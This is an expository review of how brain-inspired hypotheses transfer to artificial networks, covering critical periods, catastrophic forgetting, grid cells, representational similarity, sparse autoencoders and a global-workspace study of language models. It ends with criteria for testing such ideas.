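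Hasson and colleagues argue that a learner with enough varied experience rarely has to extrapolate. Their main example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 140 million parameters. It learned from 200 million images of 8 million people and reached 95% to 99% accuracy on common tests, which included people it had never seen. They note that the brain also has the capacity to learn this way, with about 300 million adjustable synapses in each cubic millimetre of cortex.

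Hasson and colleagues also explain some human limits by experience. People know only about 5,000 faces and are often worse at telling apart faces from groups they rarely see. They say that FaceNet would show the same weakness if its training images left out East Asian faces, and predict that training it on only 5,000 people would make its performance more human-like. If they are right, such limits come from the data and should disappear when the data change.

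Critics doubt that fitting is enough. Brenden Lake and colleagues argued in 2017 that people can learn a new concept from one or a few examples because they build causal models of the world, which also let them imagine situations they have never encountered. Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals have too little time to learn most of what they do, and that much of their behavior must therefore come from wiring specified by their genes. Hasson and colleagues partly accept Lake's point, saying that current direct-fit models fall short on some high-level cognitive tasks. They also treat evolution as a fitting process. This accommodates innate wiring but makes the theory harder to test, because learning and inheritance then both count as fitting.

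The argument is more useful as a warning about interpretation than as an established theory of the brain. Hasson and colleagues caution that the structure of FaceNet's final layer generally reflects the structure of faces in the world and shouldn't be mistaken for an intrinsic property of the network. A researcher who finds similar structure in a brain and a network should therefore check whether similar input explains the match.

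### Starting small

Children begin with short memories and hear many simple sentences, which might make language easier to learn. Jeffrey Elman tested this idea in *Incremental Learning, or The Importance of Starting Small* in 1991, and published a fuller account in 1993. He trained recurrent networks to predict the next word in sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls", where the verb "see" must agree with "boys" rather than the nearer word "dogs".

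The networks failed when Elman trained them on the full mixture of simple and complex sentences from the start. They succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. They also succeeded with the full mixture when he limited their memory, erasing it after every three or four words at first and then less and less often. Elman suggested that a child's limited memory might be an advantage, because it hides the long sentences until the child has learned the basic patterns.

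Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, found that similar networks didn't need simplified input. Their longer study, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), found that they didn't need limited memory either. When Rohde and Plaut made the artificial language more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, starting small made learning worse. These restrictions help a network connect a noun to its verb across the words in between, but a network trained only on simple sentences at first can't use them that way.

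Rohde and Plaut also found that a network could fail to learn complex sentences if its initial weights were very small. Elman's networks may therefore have failed because of a training setting, not because of a general need to start small. A recurrent network also tends to learn short-range patterns before long-range ones on its own, so withholding long sentences at first may add little.

Curriculum learning, which presents training data in a planned order, often from easy to hard, remains popular in work on small language models. It was the most common approach in the 2025 BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the best entries instead changed the training objective or the architecture.

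*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews this research and reports that ordering the data by sentence length, variety of words or grammatical complexity has not consistently improved results. Ordering examples by how they affect the model's own predictions has had substantial effects, but such orders may have no counterpart in children. The general idea of choosing an order has therefore been more useful than the particular order suggested by child development.

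### Critical periods

A critical period is an early stage of life in which an animal needs normal experience to develop an ability. For example, a child with an untreated cataract may have poor vision in that eye for life, even after a successful operation. Biologists usually attribute this to chemical changes that make the brain less plastic. Artificial networks have no such changes, so one might expect them to recover from poor early training.

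Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found that image classifiers can fail to recover fully from blurred images early in training. They first trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images blurred by shrinking them from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again, and varied how long this phase lasted. They then trained each network for 160 more epochs (passes through the data) on sharp images, so every network saw the same number of sharp images. If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 epochs, final accuracy was much lower, with an error rate up to three times the normal value.

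To find the most sensitive time, they blurred the images for only 40 epochs and varied the starting point. The damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, in the middle of the phase of fastest learning, and there was little or none when it began late in training. Other early changes had different effects:

- Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels caused no lasting damage.
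- Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Noise teaches the network nothing about images, whereas blur teaches it that they contain no fine detail.
- Adding layers made the damage from blurring worse.

Achille and colleagues also saw critical periods in other architectures and with a constant learning rate, so the usual practice of lowering the learning rate during training can't be the whole explanation. A follow-up, *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), reports them in networks whose units only add up weighted inputs. These results are good evidence that a critical period doesn't require biological ageing, but they don't show that critical periods in brains have the same cause.

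People who move to a new country after childhood usually find the new language harder to master than young children do, but they keep their first language, while young children can lose theirs completely. Korean-born adoptees in France no longer recognized Korean as adults, even though some had lived in Korea for as long as eight years.

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, looked for both effects in GPT-2 (137 million parameters) and RoBERTa (125 million). They trained each model from scratch on English and either German or Finnish, using 600 million tokens and six epochs per language. Some models alternated between the two languages from the beginning, while others started the second only after finishing the first.

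Models that started English late learned it as well as or better than those that had both languages from the start, which is the opposite of the human pattern. They also quickly forgot nearly all of their first language once training on it stopped. Extending training to 48 epochs per language did not prevent this forgetting.

In another experiment, Constantinescu and colleagues varied the language that models learned first. Models that began with a language related to English predicted English slightly better, but scores on English grammar showed no clear pattern. Models that began with the programming language Java did better on grammar than most models that began with a human language other than English. These differences could be random, but they give little support to the idea that a related first language makes a second language's grammar easier for a model to learn.

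The results from vision and language are compatible. Blurring removes the fine detail that early layers need, and the network is already organized around coarse shapes when that detail returns. A first language teaches a model many skills that help with a second, such as keeping track of which words go together. Switching from German to English may be more like turning images upside down, which caused no lasting damage. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the two studies also differ in architecture, task and optimizer settings. Researchers could test it by training a language model first on text with scrambled letters, which would destroy the detail that its early layers normally learn from.

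These experiments show that artificial networks share some biological limits on learning, but not all of them. Image classifiers can have critical periods without any biology, while language models can learn a second language late without the difficulty that people have.

### Learning from child-sized amounts of text

Language models typically train on trillions of words. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that by age five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much like adults. Researchers in the BabyLM Challenge try to close this gap. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard tracks, for models trained on fewer than 10 million or 100 million words, and a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

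BLiMP is the most common test of grammar in this research. Each item pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model should give the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

| Learner | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million words | 75% |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 100 million words | 86% |
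| Individual adults | – | Close to 90% |

GPT-BERT scores close to individual adults on BLiMP, which mostly covers common constructions. On a harder test of rarer constructions, GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65%. It did barely better than chance at forming questions, and Bazin and colleagues report that training it on more text, up to 50 million words, didn't help.

More recent entries have not clearly improved on these scores. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the 2026 leaderboard, as of May, was 80.75%, from the 100-million-word track. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading models from the 10-million-word track in September, including two of the team's own, and reports BLiMP scores from 67% to 73%. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, these models scored between 36% and 41%, where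 guessing would give 37.5%. The scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-BERT's in 2024, when models could read the same text any number of times. Since 2025, models in the smallest track may read only 100 million words in total, or ten passes through 10 million words.

Making the text more like a child's experience has not reliably helped. Bazin and colleagues note that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either conversations with children or Wikipedia scored the same on BLiMP. Adding images hasn't closed the gap either. In 2025 the only entry in the track that combined text and images scored below the organizers' own models. However, *The BabyLM Challenge*, a participant's essay in The Transmitter, says that some inspiration from human language acquisition can improve learning.

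In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) raised their multilingual score 11 points above the baseline, partly by having a large language model summarize and translate the training text. Their model ranked first in its track when they submitted it. This is useful engineering, but it makes the comparison with children less direct, because the model that rewrote the text had presumably been trained on far more language than any child hears.

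Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models don't settle whether grammar can be learned from a child's input without innate knowledge of language. For someone studying artificial networks, the results are a reason not to base predictions about what a model can learn on what a child can learn. Models trained on only as many words as a child encounters still do worse than people on many tests, but developers can train them on vastly more text.

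### Replay and protected weights

Two ideas associated with the brain have helped reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability to do an old task while training on a new one. Replay mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training data. Weight protection penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for the old task.

The best-known method of weight protection is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. They took inspiration from evidence that brains preserve memories by making some synapses less plastic. While the network learns task B, EWC minimizes

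L = L_B + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after learning task A, Fᵢ estimates how strongly that weight affects the network's outputs on A, and λ sets the strength of the protection.

The earlier network with two hidden units shows how the methods differ. Task A activates both units and requires an output of 2, while task B activates only the first and requires 0. After learning A, both output weights are 1. With a squared error, Fᵢ is the square of the activation that the weight multiplies, so it is 1 for both. Training on B to the minimum of each loss gives:

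| Method | Output weights | Output for A (should be 2) | Output for B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| EWC, λ = 9 | 0.9 and 1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Replay of A | 0 and 2 | 2 | 0 |

With EWC, the errors on the two tasks always add up to 1, so a larger λ only moves error from A to B. Replay finds weights that solve both tasks, because training on examples of A raises the second weight as the first one falls. EWC penalizes each weight's change separately, even though these two changes cancel out for task A. A version that also recorded how pairs of weights interact would find the solution, but storing this for every pair is impractical in a large network.

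Constantinescu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in language models. Continuing to train on the first language completely prevented the models from forgetting it. This slowed GPT-2's learning of the second language but helped RoBERTa's. EWC also preserved the first language, but keeping performance on it at the original level raised the loss on the second language by about 1.5. If the loss is averaged per token, the typical probability assigned to the correct token fell by a factor of about 4.5.

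A smaller follow-up adds little evidence about how EWC works inside a model. In *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) trained a two-layer model on a few thousand sentences. EWC reduced changes to important weights by only about 6% and had almost no effect on how similar the transformer layers' activations were before and after. They ran each condition once and didn't record the size of the penalty during training, so the penalty may have been too weak.

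In image tests, replay has often worked much better than EWC. Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias (2019) taught networks the ten handwritten digits two at a time, then asked them to tell all ten apart. Accuracy was about 20% with EWC, the same as with no protection against forgetting. It was about 91% with replay, in which the network also trained on imitations of old digits generated by a second network, and 98% when the network learned all the digits together. EWC did very well in an easier version that told the network which pair each digit came from, so its value depends heavily on the task.

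Replay also matters in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained networks to play Atari games by storing past moves and learning from random samples of them. In the game Breakout, the average score was 317 with replay and 10 without. In River Raid it was about 7,450 with replay and 2,870 without.

The biological account explains only part of this success. In animals, the hippocampus, a brain region important for new memories, repeats patterns of activity from recent experience, especially during sleep. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that this repetition lets the cortex mix new memories with old ones and so avoid interference. They based the proposal partly on forgetting in artificial networks, so each field influenced the other.

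Mnih and colleagues' random sampling is quite different from replay in the hippocampus, which often repeats events in order, sometimes in reverse and usually much faster than they happened. Random samples help because consecutive moves in a game are very similar, and training on them in order pushes the weights too far towards the current situation. The formula for interference explains this benefit without reference to sleep or the hippocampus. Brain science gave researchers good reason to try replay and weight protection, but they had to test both on artificial networks to find out which one worked and when.

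## How to judge whether a brain-based hypothesis will transfer

Researchers cannot test every idea from neuroscience as thoroughly as they have tested replay and weight protection, so they need a way to choose which ideas to test and to judge afterwards whether a resemblance between brains and networks is meaningful. Some start from the view that the two should resemble each other whenever they solve the same problem.

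### Why similar tasks might produce similar solutions

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins gave a general argument for this view in 2021. They argued that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, which they call the contravariance principle. Two systems that solve a hard task therefore probably work in similar ways, even if one is a brain and the other an artificial network, while two that solve an easy task may have little in common. If the principle holds, neuroscience is a good source of hypotheses about any network that performs a hard task brains also perform.

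In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argue that pictures and texts record the same world, so models that learn from either should, as they improve, come to represent that world in the same way. To test this, they used captioned pictures to compare which items a vision model and a language model represented as most similar. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, where 1 would mean complete overlap, and they leave open whether this is strong or weak alignment.

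Both arguments give a reason to expect some resemblance, but a researcher also needs to know how hard a task must be before its solutions converge, and what will be similar when they do.

### Grid cells that came from modelling choices

Several groups had reported that recurrent networks develop units like grid cells when they learn path integration, the ability to track one's position from one's own movements. The task alone seemed to have led the networks to the brain's solution. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to test this claim in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). Each network received a starting point and a series of velocities in a square arena 2.2 m wide, and had to report the position.

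Most networks learned to do this with an error below 10 cm, but few developed anything like a grid cell. The test was lenient, since a network needed only one grid-like unit to pass. The search also focused on settings that had produced grid cells before.

Whether the networks developed grid cells depended on the format of the output they were trained to produce. Grid cells did not appear when networks had to give coordinates, or when each output unit had to respond to one place with a simple bump of activity. They appeared when the target was a bump surrounded by a dip, in one particular mathematical form. Real place cells, the neurons this output was meant to imitate, have no such dip. With a closely related target, only one of 1,086 runs produced clear grids, and two runs with the same settings but different random starting weights did not.

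The width of the bump also determined the spacing of the grid, so the networks did not predict the spacing found in animals. Almost every network had a single spacing, whereas brains have several. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) suggests that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

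The contravariance principle helps researchers choose a hypothesis only if they can tell beforehand whether a task is hard enough. A defender of the principle could fairly reply that path integration in an empty arena is easy, so it should have many solutions, and Schaeffer and colleagues propose further training objectives that might produce grid cells more reliably. But if researchers call a task easy only after the expected resemblance to the brain fails to appear, no result could count against the principle.

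### Similar geometry from different features

Researchers often compare a brain with a network using representational similarity analysis (RSA). They show both systems the same stimuli, measure how much each system's responses differ between every pair of stimuli, and correlate the two lists of differences. The method is popular because it doesn't require matching neurons to units.

A high correlation can still hide a complete difference in what the systems detect. Suppose one system registers only how glossy an object is and another only how round it is:

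| Object | Gloss | Roundness |
|---|---|---|
| Light bulb | 9 | 8 |
| Balloon | 8 | 9 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 |

The differences between pairs (bulb and balloon, bulb and dog, balloon and dog) are 1, 8 and 7 for gloss and 1, 7 and 8 for roundness. Their correlation is 0.97, although the two systems detect different properties. Replacing the balloon with a polished metal box that has a gloss of 8 and a roundness of 1 lowers the correlation to −0.38, even though both systems stay the same.

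Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues produced the same effect in trained image classifiers in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022). They added a single coloured pixel to each training image, in a position that revealed the image's class. They chose the positions so that the distances between pixels matched the differences between classes in a normal network. A network trained on these images relied entirely on the pixel and did no better than chance without it. When the test images also contained the pixels, this network's similarity score with a normal network was about as high as the score between two normal networks.

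They then repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of the visual pathway. A network that relied on a small patch matched the monkeys' responses as well as a network trained normally on the photographs. With the patches in other positions, the match was significantly worse.

These positions were contrived, and an ordinary photograph contains no pixel that reveals its class. But Dujmović and colleagues point out that the hierarchy of natural categories can have a similar effect. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a system that uses texture can arrange the categories in much the same way as one that uses shape. The same caution applies to Huh and colleagues' measure, because it also compares which items lie close together.

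### Marr's three levels

Two systems can be similar in one respect and different in another, so a claim of similarity has to specify what is similar. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which a system can be explained. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate them with a cash register:

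- The computational level is what the system does and why. The register adds prices.
- The algorithmic level is how it represents the information and which steps it follows. It might add decimal digits from right to left and carry, or work in binary, where 89 + 12 = 101 becomes 1011001 + 0001100 = 1100101.
- The implementation level is which physical parts carry out the steps. They may be gears or transistors.

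When a brain and an artificial network do the same task, the task constrains what they compute more than the algorithms they use, and it constrains their parts least. For example, any two systems that add correctly must give the same sums, but they can use different steps to get them. Arguments from convergence therefore give much stronger support to the claim that both systems separate face identity from lighting than to the claim that both have a patch of neighbouring units for faces.

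*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that in many interpretability studies, researchers find a part that affects a behaviour and treat this as an explanation. According to the paper, neuroscientists knew for a long time where the brain processes speech, but they understood what each region contributed only after someone had worked out the steps that recognizing speech requires. Knowing the parts can also help researchers work out the steps, because the available parts limit which algorithms are possible.

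Some researchers try to avoid borrowed assumptions by starting from the smallest parts and working upwards. Vilas and colleagues argue that these researchers must still make assumptions about which parts to record and which behaviours to test, and that unstated assumptions are harder to check. For example, some researchers looked for meaning in single units only because earlier studies had found it there.

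### Seven questions

The evidence so far suggests seven questions to ask about a hypothesis from neuroscience:

1. Is the cause of the trait in brains also present in the network? Brains have to pay for long connections, for example, whereas ordinary training doesn't charge for them.
2. Could another cause produce the trait? Kashtan and Alon's circuits became modular because their goals changed, without any cost on wiring. The grid-cell networks are a warning here, because the other cause may be a choice that the researchers made.
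3. At which of Marr's levels is the claim? Evidence that a model solves a problem as people do doesn't show that it has the same parts, and evidence of similar parts doesn't show that they do the same work.
4. Does the method give the right answer on a system whose workings are known? Jonas and Kording's microprocessor seemed to contain transistors for particular games.
5. Which null model is the result compared with? Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, trace several misleading findings to missing baselines.
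6. What result would refute the claim? Leavitt and Morcos regard the lack of an answer as the main obstacle to progress in interpretability.
7. Does the finding hold across training runs and models? The grid cells that appeared with one random start and not with two others show why a single network isn't enough.

Researchers can answer the questions about causes, levels and refuting results before a study begins. The other answers require experiments.

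Saliency maps show why a baseline matters. They highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision, such as a cat's ears. Leavitt and Morcos describe a test in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. Many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. These maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, and they looked convincing because people notice edges too.

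*A Path Already Walked*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, applies this lesson to network neuroscience, the study of brains as graphs of connected regions. It calls for a "disciplined import" of that field's measures and null models rather than a loose analogy. This requires researchers to first specify what a graph of a transformer represents. The paper lists eight ideas to carry over and gives a criterion for failure for each, but it reports no experiments on transformers.

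### Making a claim that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos also examine an assumption from neuroscience, that units which respond selectively to one class of image are especially important. They trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, so that such units hardly developed, because ablation only removes a unit from a network that has already learned to rely on it. The networks largely did without selective units, and some performed better. The assumption was wrong because units that often develop in networks aren't necessarily units the networks need.

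They show how to turn a vague hypothesis into a strong one in four steps. Applied to theory of mind, the steps could look like this:

1. "Theory-of-mind units are the foundation of social reasoning in language models." No result could clearly count against this.
2. "Some units respond more to false-belief stories than to stories about outdated photographs." Researchers can test this, but some units will show the preference by chance.
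3. "Ablating these units lowers scores on false-belief questions." This tests a causal claim, though damage to almost any units might lower the scores.
4. "Ablating these units harms false-belief questions more than equally difficult questions about photographs, and the harm grows with each unit's preference. If the model relies instead on directions across many units, removing such a direction will do more harm than removing the units."

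The last version specifies a control and a rival explanation, so researchers would learn something about the model even from a negative result.

Even a well-controlled ablation leaves open what the ablated part does. Hu and colleagues offer principles for this later stage. They advise researchers to:

- treat the choice of measurement, and the choice between units, features and circuits, as part of the hypothesis
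- separate information that is present from information that the system uses
- find out what a part does, beyond the fact that it matters
- work out how the parts depend on one another
- check which of these findings survive in other networks.

Two of their examples from animals show why the middle steps are difficult. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one song region disrupts singing immediately, whereas destroying it impairs singing only for a while. The sudden silencing also disturbs regions further along the pathway. In mice that are preparing a movement, activity in one half of a motor area recovers after researchers briefly silence it. When they silence both halves, activity doesn't recover by the end of the delay before the movement, so each half can restore the other. An interpretability researcher can copy this design by ablating two candidate parts separately and then together.

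These principles would apply to any mechanism, whether or not the idea came from a brain. They are most useful after a first result and don't help much in choosing which biological idea to try.

### Sparse coding: a method that outgrew its rationale

Olshausen and Field's 1996 method, which produced striped filters from natural images, is also an ancestor of the sparse autoencoder. It rebuilds an image patch x as a sum of patterns φᵢ, each with an activation aᵢ, and minimizes

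|x − Σ aᵢφᵢ|² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt patch. The second is a penalty on activity, where S can be the absolute value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To get a sparse autoencoder, researchers replace the image patch with a model's activations and train a small network to calculate the aᵢ in one step. In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to separate the senses of a word within its vector. In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues and a group at Anthropic both applied sparse autoencoders to the activations inside language models.

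One reason the brain uses a sparse code is to save energy, and that reason doesn't carry over to language models. The sparse autoencoder does penalize activity, but only because researchers added the penalty.

Another reason does carry over. A scene contains only a few of all possible objects, and a passage of text concerns only a few of all possible topics. A model can exploit this to store more features than it has dimensions. Suppose it represents features A, B and C as three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and reads each one by a dot product followed by ReLU:

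| Active features | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, it can be read perfectly, but when all three are active, their arrows cancel and nothing remains. Packing features together therefore works when few are active at once, for reasons that don't depend on energy use. This rationale is at the algorithmic level. It implies that few features are active at once, but it doesn't imply that few units are active.

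In 2022 Lee Sharkey and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features and found that the method could recover them. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues used transformers with random weights as a null model. Automatic scoring rated many of the features that sparse autoencoders found in these transformers about as interpretable as those from trained models. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the feature. Features also vary between autoencoders with different random starts, but Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the space the features cover together is more reproducible.

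Sparse coding transferred successfully as a way to search for features. Its success doesn't show that language models use a sparse code for the same reason the brain does, and its origin in neuroscience isn't evidence that any particular feature is real.

### A global workspace in language models

Global workspace theory tries to explain conscious access, the ability to report and reason with some of the information in one's brain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts an image that comes to mind with the circuits that adjust a reader's posture without the reader noticing. According to the theory, the brain has many specialized processors that work separately, and a few items at a time enter a shared workspace that broadcasts them to all the processors.

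Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a counterpart to conscious access in Claude models. They took five properties from research on conscious access: a person can report the information, control it deliberately, reason with it and use it for many purposes, while most processing goes on without it. They used only the ability to report to find candidate representations, then tested whether those representations had the other four properties.

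Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the words the model will produce now or later. For layer ℓ it calculates

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the residual stream at that layer and h_final is the stream at the last layer. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Suppose one direction raises the score for "dog" by 1 in each of four contexts, while another changes it by +4, −2, −1 and −1. Their averages are 1 and 0, so the lens selects only the direction that promotes "dog" in general. The researchers call the set of activations that they can build from a few such directions the J-space.

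| What the theory predicts | What they did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate control | Asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence | "9" and then "7" appeared in the J-space |
| Use in reasoning | Replaced "ant" with "spider" during a question about the number of legs | The answer changed from 6 to 8 |
| Use for many purposes | Replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read Spanish text | It named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" and the franc in answer to other questions |
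| No role in routine processing | Made the same replacement while the model continued the text | It went on writing in Spanish |
| Limited capacity | Counted the active directions | About 25 at once, which further analysis reduced to roughly six separate ideas |

The most informative result is that the model kept writing in Spanish. If the replacement had simply damaged or overwritten everything the model knew about the language, the model should have switched to French or written nonsense. Changing other parts of the activations had much less effect on reasoning, which supports the same conclusion.

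The J-space resembles the brain's workspace more in function than in structure. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the model has the brain's separate processors or its recurrent loops. According to the theory, human workspace neurons are a distinct population with long-range connections, whereas the J-space consists of directions in ordinary units. Broadcasting also has a simpler explanation in a transformer than in a brain, because a common format in the residual stream lets the model write an intermediate result once and use it many times.

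*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains comments Anthropic invited from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the main developers of global workspace theory. Because they have an interest in the theory's success, their objections are more telling than their praise. They call the finding of a global workspace in language models a landmark, but list important differences from the human one. In people, a stimulus enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, which they call ignition. The original paper had not fully established ignition in language models, although later analyses showed ambiguous information resolving into one interpretation in the later layers. The models' workspace also appears to hold more than the three or four items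 usual in people.

In the same collection, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream with shared mechanisms. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace as the theory describes it, with modules and global broadcast. They find strong support for the weakest claim but only suggestive evidence for a unified stream. The lens selects directions for their influence on what the model says, so we should expect those directions to have wide effects, and each might produce them by a separate route.

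Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open model. *J-Space*, a post on the Hugging Face website, also reproduces a small example and concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. The paper takes no position on this.

### Applying the questions

These are the questions that researchers can answer before a study, applied to five of the assumptions in earlier sections:

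| Assumption | Is the brain's cause present? | Another possible cause | Level | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring cost puts related units together | No | None within an ordinary layer | Implementation | Related units are no closer than shuffled ones |
| Localizers find units that carry out a function | Unknown | Interference between tasks | Implementation | Ablating them does no more harm than ablating matched controls |
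| Image networks build objects from edges and parts | Partly: natural images and a layered design | Images reward simple filters first | Algorithmic | Recognition doesn't depend on how parts fit together |
| Mental labels name real features | Not the body or social life behind human categories | Training text describes minds | Computational or algorithmic | The feature doesn't separate the category from near misses |
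| Critical periods limit later learning | No: the network has no chemical ageing | Early data organize the weights | Computational | Late training works as well as early training |

The remaining questions concern the quality of the evidence:

| Assumption | Check on a known system | Null model | Other runs and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring cost | Formulas with known parts | Shuffled positions | Layout varies with the random start |
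| Localizers | The microprocessor gave false functions | Random units; equally active ones would be better | Studies of language models conflict |
| Visual hierarchy | A hand-built curve detector worked like the original | Networks that ignore the arrangement of parts | Early filters recur; reliance on texture has fallen in some newer models |
| Mental labels | Few checks with planted features | A rival list of labels, which NeuroCogMap lacked | Features differ between autoencoders |
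| Critical periods | Not needed, because researchers control the training | The same training without the early deficit | Found with blurred images but not with a second language |

A brain-based hypothesis can transfer even when its biological cause is missing from artificial networks, because another cause can produce the same trait, as with critical periods. The wiring assumption is different because nothing in ordinary training has the same effect as a penalty on long connections.

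### The hardest case: modules without an energy cost

The list is weakest on energy. Han and colleagues found functional modules in language models in their study of 46 tasks. Someone who asked only whether the models share the brain's energy constraints would have predicted no such modules and might have advised against looking for them.

Asking about other causes avoids this mistake, since interference between tasks is a possible alternative. But an imaginative researcher can think of another cause for almost any trait, and then no hypothesis would ever fail, so the alternative needs to make a prediction of its own.

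The energy and interference explanations for modules make different predictions. In Dorrell and colleagues' analysis, penalising energy use can favour separate units whether or not the tasks conflict, whereas interference depends on conflict. Researchers could train small language models on pairs of tasks, independently varying how much the tasks conflict and whether the loss penalises activity. If the overlap between the units used for each task stayed the same as conflict increased, interference would be a poor explanation for the modules.

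A missing cause is weaker evidence against a hypothesis when other causes could produce the same effect. The reordering argument rules out anatomical modules as a product of an ordinary loss. The missing energy cost removes only one reason to expect functional modules, so it should lower a researcher's confidence in finding them, but it isn't grounds to stop looking.

### Hindsight and advance predictions

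The list has a weakness too, because it comes from cases whose outcomes were already known, and it is easy to find a rule that fits a few past cases. If coin flips decided the answers to the seven questions for each of five cases, there would still be a 20% chance that at least one question would correctly sort the cases into successes and failures. The chance would be higher if researchers could also combine questions.

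Schaeffer and colleagues raise the same concern about grid cells. They think it very unlikely that trained networks would have predicted grid cells if neuroscientists hadn't already discovered them. Researchers knew what they were looking for and could adjust the model until grid cells appeared.

Some neuroscientists suggested that brains might contain high-low frequency detectors before Ding and colleagues reported a partial match in mice. But they were reasoning from artificial networks to brains, and they relied on expert judgment rather than a list of criteria.

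The workspace study is a better example of transfer from brains to networks. The properties it tested came from research on people. The researchers chose representations only because the model could report them, so four of the properties could have been absent. Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a new test, based on how people learn that one stimulus predicts another. This learning seems to require conscious access when there is a gap between the stimuli, but not when they overlap. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic suggested a version for Claude, in which a first word such as "violin" always predicts a last word such as "river", with a varying number of other words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired the prediction across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

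A successful advance prediction should look like this, but a longer gap may also make the task harder, and damage often affects harder tasks first. The test therefore needs a second task that is equally hard but doesn't depend on the workspace.

No published study appears to have used criteria like these to forecast which ideas from neuroscience would transfer. The eight proposals in *A Path Already Walked* would be a good first test, because they already have failure criteria and the paper reports no results that could influence the forecasts. One group could answer the questions about causes and levels for each proposal and estimate its probability of success, while another ran the experiments without seeing those estimates. To show that the criteria help, the forecasts would have to be more accurate than a simple baseline, such as giving every proposal the same probability.
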